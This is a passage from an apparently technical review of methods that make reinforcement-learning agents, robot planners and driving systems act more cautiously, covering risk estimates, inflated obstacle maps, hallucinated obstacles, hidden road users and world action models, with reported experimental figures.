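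It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the overestimation. Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The closest comparison, another safety critic that estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among 20 networks, also reached almost no failures, but later in training. Overestimation may matter most early in training, when the critic has the least data.

### When every state looks dangerous

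Agents can also learn to overestimate risk without anyone intending it. An agent that receives heavy penalties early in training may start avoiding almost everything, and then it never gathers the experience that would correct the overestimate. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, using Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water.

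The researchers made four versions of the island, with the start, the goal and the water in different places, and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a route. Entering the water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal brings a reward. The agent can move in four directions but has no action for standing still. They trained DQNs that saw an image of the whole grid. Some also received an accurate measure of danger, the number of steps from the agent's cell to the nearest water.

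Both kinds of agent explored at first. The DQN without the distance soon gave low values to every state, risky or not. It stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode hit the 100-step limit. This kept it out of the water, but it did not reliably reach the goal. The DQN with the distance gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps from it. It kept exploring and eventually learned the optimal policy.

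Mani and colleagues interpret the uniformly low values as an overestimate of risk, but the values may be low partly because an agent that rarely finds the goal has little reason to value any state highly. The pessimism also came from the agent's own early failures, not from anyone raising its risk estimate. Even so, the result is the main argument against raising an agent's estimate of danger everywhere. To be careful, an agent has to tell safer options from riskier ones, and it can't do that if they all look equally bad.

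Very strict limits can have a similar effect. In another task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. The researchers trained it with CPO, a standard method that maximises reward while keeping the average cost of failures under a limit. With a limit of 0.01, the hand learned not to move. They also reset a DQN during training to free it from its early experience, but this caused many more failures and barely improved performance.

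### An accurate estimate as an input

In most environments nobody can supply the exact distance to danger, so the agent has to learn it. In SRPL, Mani and colleagues' method, a network called the steps-to-cost model uses the current state to predict how many steps remain until the next unsafe state, up to a horizon of 40 or 80 steps. It groups the steps in fours to keep the output short and outputs a probability for each group. The last group also includes cases where the agent reaches no unsafe state within the horizon.

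After each episode, the program labels every visited state with the number of actions the agent took before it reached an unsafe state. If the episode was safe, the label is the horizon itself. The model then trains on the loss

−log(probability that the model gave to the correct label)

Suppose the agent has visited a state ten times, failing soon afterwards on three visits and staying safe on the other seven. The average loss is lowest when the output assigns a probability of 0.3 to failing soon and 0.7 to staying safe. Training therefore doesn't exaggerate the risk, as it does for the fear model in intrinsic fear, which trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples. The estimate does depend on the agent's recent behaviour, so a state can look dangerous because an earlier, less skilled version of the policy often failed there.

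SRPL adds these probabilities to the policy's normal observations, and ordinary training determines how the policy uses them. The table compares two existing methods, CPO and CRPO, with versions marked SR, which receive the probabilities. In the driving task, SafeMetaDrive, each collision has a cost. In PointGoal1, a navigation task from Safety Gym, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas.

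| Method | Pen task: return | Pen task: failures | Driving: success | Driving: total cost | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 | 6.25 | 1.61 |
| SR-CPO | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 | 11.63 | 1.49 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 | 7.49 | 1.58 |
| SR-CRPO | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 | 10.49 | 1.51 |

Failures and costs are totals over training, except in the last column. In all these comparisons, the agent with the estimate got more reward and had fewer accidents. Reward often rose by a large amount, but cost on the driving and navigation tasks sometimes fell only slightly. Results also varied widely between the five training runs. For example, SR-CPO's 47% success rate has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The estimate helped most when the observations were hard to interpret. It raised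 CPO's return on PointGoal1 from 6.45 to 11.63 with laser distance readings, and from 2.54 to 8.13 with camera images.

The steps-to-cost model also worked on a task it hadn't been trained on. Mani and colleagues trained it on PointButton1, where the agent has to press the right buttons and avoid moving obstacles, then froze it and used it on PointGoal1. A new policy learned faster with the frozen model than without one. A model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 gave better final results, because the hazards in the two tasks differ. A fine-tuned version of the old model matched those results and brought costs under the limit sooner.

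One weakness is the short horizon. The model rates the entrance to a long one-way track as safe when the disaster at the end is many steps away, even though an agent that enters can no longer avoid it.

In all these experiments, the policy learned with an unaltered estimate. They don't show what a trained policy would do if an engineer falsified the estimate, for instance by shifting most of the probability to the first four steps. The policy might slow down, because in training such an estimate usually came shortly before an accident. Or it might ignore the estimate, because it still receives the original observation, which shows a clear road.

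### Selective and general pessimism

Mani and colleagues also tested CSC on the Safety Gym tasks. It kept costs lower than CVPO, another method that learns from stored experience, did, but it performed worse on the tasks. When they gave CSC's policy the steps-to-cost estimate as an input, it learned much faster. An agent can therefore combine a cautious filter with accurate information about where the danger is.

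The success of conservative critics is compatible with the failure on the island. CSC raises risk estimates most for actions that the policy has recently begun to favour, so the agent can still rank its options, which the island agent could no longer do. The two cases also differ in what counts as success. A slower learner that falls half as often may be the better choice if one fall would wreck an expensive robot, but avoiding water is little use if a cheap simulated agent never reaches its goal.

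Mani and colleagues made safety a higher priority on the pen task and a walking task, either by tightening the cost limit or by increasing the weight on failures at the start of training. Failures and task performance both fell in every method they examined. Agents with the steps-to-cost estimate lost less performance for the same reduction in failures.

### Risk that changes how an action is valued

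The steps-to-cost model rates states, but in many situations the danger depends on what the agent does next. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict a separate risk for each available action. One of their test problems is an automatic insulin pump. Two patients can have the same blood sugar reading while one is still absorbing a meal, so a dose that suits one may be dangerous for the other. The controller estimates the risk of each dose from the last 24 minutes of readings and doses.

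It also has five networks that each estimate the value of an action. The highest of the five estimates is the optimistic value and the lowest is the pessimistic one. The predicted risk ρ determines the mixture:

gated value = (1 − ρ) × optimistic value + ρ × pessimistic value

The formula therefore lowers a risky action's value only to the extent that the five networks disagree about it. If they all give the same value, raising ρ does not change it. A second rule then removes every action with a risk above 0.25. If no action remains, the controller takes the one with the lowest risk, regardless of value. As in CSC, an action constraint operates alongside the changed estimate.

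An example shows how the two rules interact. Suppose the networks value dose A at between 2 and 10 and dose B at between 6 and 7, and both have a risk estimate of 0.1. The gated values are 9.2 and 6.9, so the controller chooses A. If an engineer raises the risk estimate for A to 0.25, its gated value falls to 8.0 and the controller still chooses it. At 0.26, the filter removes A and the controller switches to B. Without the filter, the controller would switch only at about 0.39. Because the filter removes any dose with a risk estimate above 0.25, the pessimistic value never gets more than a quarter of the weight in a choice.

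For the filter, raising every risk estimate by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.1. This is an easy way to make the controller more cautious, but it makes a changed estimate hard to distinguish from a stricter rule. If the increase puts the estimated risk of every dose above the threshold, benefits no longer affect the controller's choice.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller for 14 simulated days on virtual patients with diabetes. With the controller, adults' blood sugar was in the healthy range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% under PPO, which has no safety mechanism, and 74.4% under a planner that explicitly tracks the probabilities of hidden conditions. For adolescents, the figures were 71.6%, 65.7% and 56.9%. The controller needed about a tenth of the planner's computing time. However, adults spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low blood sugar with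 the controller, compared with 2.2% under PPO.

On PointGoal1, the risk-gated agent had an average cost of 36.9 and a reward of 5.4, compared with 109.9 and 11.4 for PPO. Its cost was therefore about a third of PPO's, and its reward about half. CPO had a lower cost, 25.7, but its reward was slightly below zero.

Most of the behaviour probably depends on the hard threshold. In the insulin tests, the predicted risk was above 0.25 in 47.6% of steps. Raising the threshold let the controller choose riskier doses and could greatly increase the time with low blood sugar. Changing the weight of the risk penalty in training changed reward and cost with no steady trend. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty leaves the filter in place.

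### Policies that receive a risk limit

A designer can also give the policy a limit on how much risk it may take. If the policy trains under many different limits and receives the current one as an input, an operator can later tighten the limit without retraining. This changes how much risk the agent is allowed to take, but not its estimate of the danger.

SauteRL, a 2022 method that Mani and colleagues used for comparison, is close to this design. Its policy receives the remaining safety budget, which is the amount of cost it can still incur in the episode. Of the four standard methods, SauteRL had the lowest cost rates in Safety Gym, where the budget was 10, but the highest in the pen and driving tasks. It had 9,100 failures in the pen task and a total cost of 10,170 in the driving task, compared with 6,667 and 2,715 for CPO.

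Mani and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the pen and driving tasks, the limit allows at most one accident, so the budget stays constant until that accident happens. A policy cannot learn to respond to a number that is the same in safe and dangerous situations. In Safety Gym, the budget shrinks gradually as the agent incurs costs, so the policy has many chances to learn how to act when little of the budget remains.

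An estimate of distance to danger stays valid when the limit changes, which is an advantage. Mani and colleagues trained a policy and a steps-to-cost model under a limit of 10, then moved both to a new task with different limits. The frozen model still helped the policy learn faster. But the policy kept training under each new limit, so this doesn't show how it would have reacted to a changed limit without further training.

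### Editing what a trained network represents

Two experiments did change a trained model's estimate by editing its internal state. The earlier one gave a car information it was missing. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated cars trained to cross a junction by choosing at each step whether to go or stop. Each car observed its own position and the eight squares around it. After training, fewer than 1% of crossings ended in a collision.

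The researchers then hid all nearby vehicles from one car. With two cars on the road, only 86% of trials ended without a collision. To prevent these collisions, they trained a probe to detect from the car's hidden activations whether another vehicle was next to the junction. They used the probe to change the activations in small steps until its output indicated the vehicle that was really there. The rest of the network then computed an action from the edited activations. This prevented crashes without changing the network's weights.

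The car had already learned to stop for vehicles it could see, so the edit only had to produce an internal state that the policy could already respond to. Tucker and colleagues designed the procedure to supply correct information from a human observer, and in the experiment it restored a true belief. In principle, the same procedure could also make a car react to a vehicle that isn't there.

Such an edit can fail even if the probe is accurate. A network may store the same fact in two neurons, with the probe reading one and the policy using the other. Changing the first neuron then changes the probe's output but not the action. Tucker and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly hiding parts of the activations while the probe trained, which forces it to use every copy of the information. This helped slightly in an image classifier. Editing the classifier's activations to indicate whether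 a picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised its accuracy from 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and to 54% with the modified one. At the junction, hiding up to 80% of the activations made no significant difference.

The second experiment edited explicitly named beliefs. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts what people do when a wildfire approaches. The model takes a description of what a resident has seen and heard, and estimates the probability that the resident holds each of six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might die". The beliefs can strengthen or weaken each other. A separate part of the model, the action decoder, then predicts whether the resident will ignore the threat, look for information, prepare or act at once. The decoder gets information about the situation only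 through the six beliefs.

To test whether the beliefs drive the prediction, Chen and colleagues kept the situation the same and flipped beliefs just before the decoder. When they flipped confident beliefs, changing probabilities below 0.2 to 1 and those above 0.8 to 0, the predicted action changed in 65% of cases. When they flipped uncertain beliefs, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, it changed in only 16%.

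Part of the gap comes from the size of the edits. Flipping a confident belief changes its probability by at least 0.8, while flipping an uncertain one changes it by 0.5 to 0.6. The two tests may also have changed different numbers of beliefs at once. Still, the second result suggests that inducing caution may be hard in uncertain situations, where it seems most useful. Making the model certain of a danger it had rated at 45%, or certain of safety where it had rated the danger at 55%, usually left the prediction unchanged.

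The beliefs were effective even though they were not very accurate. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying language model, the correlation between the inferred beliefs and the residents' survey answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, depending on the belief. The model still predicted 84% of the immediate reactions correctly. During training, it adjusted the beliefs to explain people's actions, without access to the survey answers about beliefs. An internal variable can therefore strongly control a prediction even if it only roughly measures what it is named after.

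### What makes an estimate a working lever

Raising a risk estimate changes what an agent does only if some later step in the decision depends on it. In the wildfire model, the decoder had no other source of information, so it was certain to depend on the estimate. In a policy that also receives camera images, training determines how much the policy relies on the estimate.

A policy may learn to ignore a risk estimate that adds no new information. Mani and colleagues tried giving CPO a single number, the expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state under its current policy, in place of the steps-to-cost probabilities, but performance did not improve. They attribute this to CPO's cost critic, which already contained the same information. An engineer who later raised such a number might see no effect, even if the original estimate was accurate.

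Levine's warning that a probe may detect only a correlate also applies here. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), language agents chose between carrying out a request and asking the user to clarify it. Probes predicted the decision almost perfectly from the agents' activations. But on Qwen models, a simple classifier given only the wording and basic features of the request did nearly as well, scoring between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

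Designers can make a policy depend on its risk estimate by training it in situations where the estimate contains information that the other inputs lack. For example, they could hide some hazards from a robot's camera during training but still include them in the estimate. The robot would have to use the estimate to avoid accidents, so raising the estimate later should make the robot slow down. The same dependence would make the robot less safe whenever the estimate was too low.

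## Robots that act as if unseen obstacles were present

A trained policy can learn to ignore a risk estimate, but many robots choose their route with a planner, a program whose code specifies how it uses a map of the surroundings. The planner avoids any obstacle on the map, whether or not the obstacle exists. An engineer can therefore make the robot more careful by adding hazards to the map, without changing the planner.

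### Enlarged obstacles

The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software, includes a navigation program that divides the floor into a grid and gives each cell a cost. Cells that contain an obstacle get the highest cost. The next highest goes to cells closer to an obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius, which is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline. A robot centred there would certainly hit something. Further out, according to ROS's *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, the cost decays exponentially:

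cost = C × exp(−k × (d − r))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the inscribed radius, and C is just below the cost of certain collision. The factor k sets how quickly the cost falls with distance. By default, k is 10 and the added cost stops 0.55 metres from the obstacle. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives the same defaults for the newer version of the software.

Suppose a robot with an inscribed radius of 0.25 metres approaches a doorway 0.9 metres wide. The middle of the doorway is 0.45 metres from each side, so the cost there is exp(−2), or 14% of C. Lowering k to 3 raises the cost to 55% of C, which might lead the planner to choose a longer route through a wider door. If there is no other route, the robot will still use the narrow door. But if the engineer adds 0.25 metres of solid obstacle to each side of the frame, the opening shrinks to 0.4 metres and the planner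 treats the door as closed.

Adding solid obstacles clearly changes the robot's model of the world. The graded cost is ambiguous, because a robot 0.45 metres from the frame wouldn't touch it. The cost could represent the chance that the map is slightly wrong or a preference for avoiding near misses, and the planner would choose the same route either way. ROS also lets users add costs to an area with no obstacles, just to keep the robot out.

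### Invented obstacles

Robots can also learn to move through tight spaces by training with imaginary obstacles. In *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) recorded a simulated robot making random movements in an empty space for less than four minutes. For each movement, they worked out the most crowded scene that would still have allowed it, with obstacles everywhere except where the robot had driven. They altered the robot's laser scans to show these obstacles and trained a small network to produce each movement from the altered scan. They call the method Learning from Hallucination.

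The network had trained only on extremely tight scenes, so it also needed imaginary walls when it ran. An ordinary planner drew a rough route, and the program placed imaginary walls slightly more than half a robot's width to either side. In each direction, the network received the shorter of the real and imaginary distances, so an imaginary wall could never hide a real obstacle. A separate check simulated each command among the real obstacles. It slowed the robot when a collision seemed possible and replaced commands that would cause one.

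On a real course with gaps about 1.3 times the size of the robot, this system finished nine of ten runs without a collision, in 45.8 seconds on average. The robot's default planner got stuck every time. A version of that planner tuned from a human demonstration had eight clean runs but took 74.1 seconds. The imaginary walls made the robot faster rather than more cautious because they showed the network where to steer, while much of the caution came from the separate check.

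*Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment* (Xiao, Liu and Stone, 2020) aims to remove a disadvantage of permanent walls. A robot that always perceives the tightest possible space drives too conservatively when the space is open. It also can't learn when to drive fast, because the walls look the same at every speed. A network trained this way on varied speeds averaged 26.7 seconds in 300 simulated environments, compared with 13.5 seconds for one trained mostly at a single speed. The network trained on varied speeds also failed every run on a real course.

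The new method used imaginary obstacles only in training. It varied them widely and placed them further away for faster movements. After training, the robot used its real scans. The average time fell to 8.5 seconds. As with a fear signal that acts only in training, an engineer can't adjust these obstacles to make the finished robot more careful.

Adding more imaginary obstacles doesn't always make the training more useful. Ghani, Lee and Xiao (2025), in *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, point out that a dense crowd of imaginary moving obstacles tends to leave a clear corridor around the robot, so the robot never has to avoid anything. Their method instead learns the few times and places at which an obstacle must appear to make a recorded movement sensible. A program then generates many different obstacle paths through each of these points.

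*Learning Perceptual Hallucination for Multi-Robot Navigation in Narrow Hallways* (Park, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of changing robots' behaviour without changing their planner. Two robots, each 65 centimetres wide, had to pass each other in hallways as narrow as 1.6 metres. Their planner was designed for stationary surroundings, and robots that use such planners may collide or turn back when they meet. When one robot detected the other, the program added a virtual obstacle to the first robot's scan, which made it move to one side. In 192 runs with real robots, neither robot collided or turned back. The average delay was between one and seven seconds, depending on the hallway and the robots' settings.

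Park and colleagues also tried a rule that made the robots keep to a marked right-hand lane. The virtual obstacle reduced the average delay by 59% compared with this rule. The lane slowed a robot even when it was alone, while the virtual obstacle appeared only when another robot was near.

### Vehicles that might be hidden

So far the engineer has known that the added obstacles were not there, but on a road something may really be hidden. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) cite reports of driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco hitting a car hidden by a bus and a cyclist hidden by a truck. They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second while the distance it could see fell from 50 metres to 15. In one version, a stationary vehicle was beyond the crest.

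One experiment compared three versions of the same planner. The first considered only visible vehicles, kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second had a safety filter that checked each plan against vehicles that might be hidden. The filter did nothing for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third version considered possible hidden vehicles while planning, so it slowed down early and never needed the filter.

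Both safer versions make the same assumption about what might be hidden, but the filter applies it only after the planner has chosen a plan. The third version keeps only the plans under which the car could still stop safely whatever emerged from the hidden area, then picks the one that would work best if nothing emerged. This is still a constraint on plans, but the plans it excludes depend on what might be out of sight.

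The simulated car brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. With 15 metres of visible road, it can stop for a stationary vehicle just out of view only if

0.2v + v²/10 ≤ 15

which limits its speed v to about 11 metres per second. An engineer can work out this effect of the assumed vehicle before the car has driven at all.

### A pedestrian behind a parked bus

Nyberg and colleagues treat every hidden vehicle that obeys traffic rules as possible, without estimating how likely it is. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, give the car an explicit probability that a hidden road user is present. In their simulation, a car approaches a large parked object such as a bus at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. Their method draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve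 to reduce surprise.

The car's belief consists of 100 weighted particles. Each is one hypothesis about the scene, including whether a pedestrian exists and, if so, where they are and how they are moving. The believed probability of a pedestrian is the total weight of the particles that contain one. At every step, the program moves the particles forward in time, compares them with the car's latest observation, and gives more weight to those that fit it.

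This ordinary updating can lower the belief too soon. Suppose the believed probability of a pedestrian is 0.8, and half of that is on particles in which the pedestrian would be visible by now. If the car sees no one, those particles drop out and the probability falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. Two more such steps lower it to 0.33, even though the car still hasn't seen behind the bus.

The conditional reset solves this problem. As long as no pedestrian is visible and the car cannot see a particle's assumed hiding place, the program keeps moving that particle's pedestrian back there. The particle then never predicts that someone should already have appeared, so it keeps its weight. Once the car can see that the hiding place is empty, the belief that someone is there can fall. The reset discards some weak evidence that no one is there, since a person who meant to cross might well have stepped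 out already.

Chen and colleagues show one run in which they switched the reset off. The belief dropped to zero while the bus still blocked the view, and the car accelerated. When the pedestrian appeared after about 4.2 seconds, the car was going too fast to avoid a collision. With the reset, the belief persisted, and the car slowed and passed safely. The paper gives no collision rate without the reset, so the size of its average effect is unknown.

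The reset is either on or off, and how much caution it preserves depends mainly on the initial belief that a pedestrian is present. A second setting changes how the planner predicts a pedestrian will move by giving some of the particles an abrupt move, such as a rush, a reversal or a freeze. The program uses these altered particles only to compare plans and leaves the car's actual belief unchanged.

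The planner chooses an action by simulating many candidate plans against the particles. It favours plans that make progress, avoid collisions and help reveal whether someone is there. The table shows the effect of the two settings, with 600 runs per row. Times and distances come only from runs without a collision.

| Initial belief in a pedestrian | Share of abrupt moves | Collisions | Time to pass (s) | Closest distance (m) |
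|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 75.0% | 6.4 | 3.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 29.3% | 7.1 | 3.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 12.0% | 7.8 | 3.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.3% | 8.7 | 3.89 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9.5% | 8.0 | 3.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3% | 9.1 | 3.37 |

A stronger initial belief made the car brake earlier and harder, and collisions fell steadily. The first row is an extreme case, because reweighting cannot restore a hypothesis that no particle contains. Even without that row, raising the belief from 0.2 to 0.8 cut collisions by more than four fifths and increased the time by about a fifth.

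Average clearance did not rise steadily with caution. The setting with the fewest collisions had the smallest average distance to the pedestrian. One reason may be that the average leaves out crashes, so when a crash becomes a narrow escape, a small distance is added to the average and lowers it. As with the driving agents that had learned fear signals, a smaller clearance doesn't necessarily mean that a car is more likely to crash.

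Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that slowed the car near the bus regardless of its belief. The rule-based car took 7.8 seconds to pass and crashed in 41.3% of runs. With an initial belief of 0.4, the belief-based car also took 7.8 seconds but crashed in 12.0% of runs. It may have crashed less partly because its planner prepared for abrupt moves, which the rule-based car did not do.

All five test scenarios contained a pedestrian, so even a belief of 0.8 was too low. The experiment shows the benefit of correcting an underestimate, but it didn't measure how much time a car would lose at the many parked buses with nobody behind them. It also took place entirely in simulation.

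### Clearance and progress

Other simulations give a rough idea of how much time caution adds. In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 study, the car limited its speed according to the risk from imagined "phantom" road users. It took 1.48 times as long to cross a junction as it did without them, and the average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14.

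Tracking hidden areas can also give the car a wider safety margin when it would have avoided a collision anyway. In one scenario in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. With a planner that tracked hidden areas, the car stopped and waited. With the same planner but no tracking, it swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, without accounting for anyone else who might have been hidden.

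### The freezing robot problem

If enough of the scene looks dangerous, as in a dense crowd, the planner finds no acceptable path, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem.

A robot can act as if unseen obstacles were present because it is uncertain where people will go. Someone who walks at one metre per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 square metres two seconds later. A few such circles can cover a small room. A planner that must avoid every possible position then has nowhere to go, although most of the floor will be empty.

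Better predictions of each person don't solve the problem, which Trautman and Krause argue has little to do with uncertainty. Suppose two people walk towards a robot side by side in a corridor. A planner that predicts each of them perfectly, but assumes they will ignore the robot, still finds no gap. In practice, people usually move aside, and the planner fails because it assumes they won't. Enlarging the area around each person would make a gap even harder to find.

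### Ways to unfreeze a robot

One solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues start with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. They multiply these predictions by a factor that is close to 1 when two paths stay far apart and falls towards 1 − α when the paths meet. α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the assumed avoidance between people and the robot. In the most probable joint future, the two people in the corridor move apart and the robot passes between them. The robot then takes the first step of its path in that future.

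Researchers tested robot navigation in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs over about three months. In each run, the robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of their planner, which expected people to cooperate, performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

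This remedy lowers the robot's estimate of danger, so it is safe only where people make way. A member of the research team stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, and the researchers think this probably influenced the crowd.

Robots can also avoid places where they are likely to freeze. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where pedestrians will leave a robot stuck or in the way, and steer it around that zone. They report that the robot froze over 80% less often in challenging scenarios. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that instead cleared its path by asking for space through speech, arm movements and touch.

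Self-driving cars can avoid some excess caution if their planners account for what the car will see later. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) criticises earlier planners for ignoring this. A planner that treats the view around a blind corner as fixed may keep the car from entering the junction, while one that accounts for the better view a metre further on can let it creep forward and keep the option to stop.

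### How far the planner's response is predictable

An engineer can calculate how changing an obstacle in a cost map will alter the cost of every nearby cell. The code also specifies how the planner uses those costs, so the robot doesn't have to learn to respond to them. If the robot ignores an added obstacle, the engineer can trace the reason.

The effects of a virtual obstacle can still be hard to predict. To find one that helped two robots pass each other, Park and colleagues ran about 100 rounds of search with eight candidates per round and 200 simulated episodes per candidate, or roughly 160,000 episodes. The obstacle they found in a straight hallway often failed to produce smooth passing at a corner.

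The written link also covers only the planner. In Learning from Hallucination, a trained network turns the altered scan into a movement, so its response to an unfamiliar arrangement of walls has to be tested. The same is true of robot policies that generate a picture of the future together with their actions.

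## Replacing the future that a robot policy predicts

Suppose a robot predicts that the glass it is carrying will reach the table without spilling, and an engineer replaces that prediction with one in which the glass spills. If the robot uses the prediction to choose its movements, it should then act differently. This is like adding an obstacle to the robot's map, except that the false information is about the next few seconds instead of the present scene. Whether the robot becomes more careful depends on what its policy uses the prediction for, and in some designs predicting a spill should make one more likely.

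### Three ways to act on a forecast

A planner predicts the result of each candidate action and scores it. Suppose the robot can carry the glass fast or slowly. A fast delivery is worth 1, a slow one 0.8, and a spill subtracts 2. The world model predicts a 10% chance of a spill for the fast movement and 1% for the slow one. The scores are then 0.80 and 0.78, so the robot moves fast. If an engineer raises the predicted chance of a spill at high speed to 30%, the fast score drops to 0.40 and the planner switches to the slow movement. Raising both chances by the same amount lowers both scores equally, so the robot still moves fast.

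A future-first policy generates a picture of what will happen next and then infers the action that leads there, a step called inverse dynamics. Engineers usually train both steps on recordings of people doing the task. The forecast therefore works more like a goal than a warning. Suppose people in the recordings carried the glass fast 80% of the time, with the same spill rates as before. About 98% of the recorded spills would then follow a fast movement. Given a forecast of a spill, the policy would choose the fast movement 98% of the time instead of 80%. The engineer would have to insert a forecast of a slow, steady delivery to make this robot careful.

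A joint policy generates a predicted future and an action together, and each can influence the other during generation. The effect of replacing the predicted future depends on what the policy has learned as well as on its design. If it has learned which actions accompany which futures, holding the prediction fixed on a spill should make it favour movements that cause spills. The replacement may have no effect if the policy's actions depend mainly on the current camera image.

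Both future-first and joint policies are world action models. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) uses LingBot-VA as an example of the future-first design and Cosmos-Policy as an example of the joint one.

### Forecasting habits and comparing actions

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, analyses the difference between planners and policies that imitate recordings. Let h be everything the robot has observed so far, y a possible future and a an action. A policy that learns from recordings estimates how likely each future is and which action goes with it. If it draws futures at their natural frequency, it chooses action a with probability

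sum over all y of p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

which is how often people in the recordings chose a. In the glass example, 8.2% of futures contain a spill, and 98% of those go with a fast movement. The other 91.8% go with a fast movement 78% of the time. The average is 80%, the same as in the recordings. The forecast has not given the robot a new way of choosing, although it may have made the task easier to learn. The proof assumes perfect training on unlimited data.

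Replacing the predicted future can change the policy's action because it breaks the assumption that futures appear at their natural frequency. But the policy still only outputs the action that usually goes with the new future, without evaluating whether that future is desirable.

A forecast that doesn't specify an action also can't show what each action would cause. In the example it puts the chance of a spill at 8.2%, which is wrong for both the fast and the slow movement. Yu proves that some error of this kind always remains if the actions lead to different results. The complete model contains enough information to correct it:

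p(y | h, a) = p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) / p(a | h)

For a spill after a fast movement, this gives 0.082 × 0.976 / 0.8, or the correct 10%. An engineer could use these probabilities to turn the imitating policy into a planner. But they don't cover actions that nobody took in the recordings, and they can mislead if a hidden factor influenced both the action and the result. For example, if people hurried only with cups they knew were half empty, and the camera couldn't see inside, the recordings would make speed look safer than it is with a full cup.

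### Scoring an imagined accident

A program can check a world action model's proposed movements before the robot makes them, as a planner would. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma et al., 2026) lets the policy propose a short sequence of movements, then holds that sequence fixed and generates an image of its outcome. A separate network called Safe-Guard uses this image, the current camera views, the robot's state and the proposed commands to estimate the risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, the robot backs away and the policy makes a new proposal. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row.

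Safe-Guard was trained on about 25,000 short sequences, including some in which altered movements caused collisions or dropped objects. In new scenes of the training tasks, it reduced the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. On a real robot arm, it reduced the number of staged hazards that occurred from 43 out of 60 to 6.

Safe-Guard is an action constraint, because it blocks proposed actions and the policy never receives the risk estimate. A false image of an accident could affect the robot only by raising that estimate, and Safe-Guard might give more weight to the commands and camera views than to the image. *AWAM-0* (2026) describes a design that sends predicted risks back to the planner, so a changed forecast could alter the plan.

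Such checks require a world model that can predict accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested existing models on recordings that ended in collisions and found that they rarely predicted the collisions. In one example, a model called Vista made a van vanish. Another, GEM, stopped the car even though the researchers had specified a different path. A planner that relies on such a model can't distinguish a dangerous path from a cautious one.

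Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault. According to *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026), a model can have a low prediction error even if its predictions barely change when the action does, because it relies on visual patterns that usually continue. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes plausible forecasts from evidence that a model predicts the effects of actions correctly or improves decisions.

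### Corrupting and reversing the forecast

The most direct evidence on substitution comes from *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026). Tang, Wang and colleagues changed only the forecast inside trained policies. Like most world action models, these policies forecast by denoising, which turns random numbers into latents (compressed codes for future images) over several steps. The researchers tested two policies whose action part can read these latents as they form. Each forecast had two consecutive future slots.

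One intervention corrupted the content of each slot by mixing in noise at a strength of 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, but kept each channel's mean and variance. The other reversed the order of the two slots during the last quarter, the last half or all of the denoising. Neither changed the latents for the current image.

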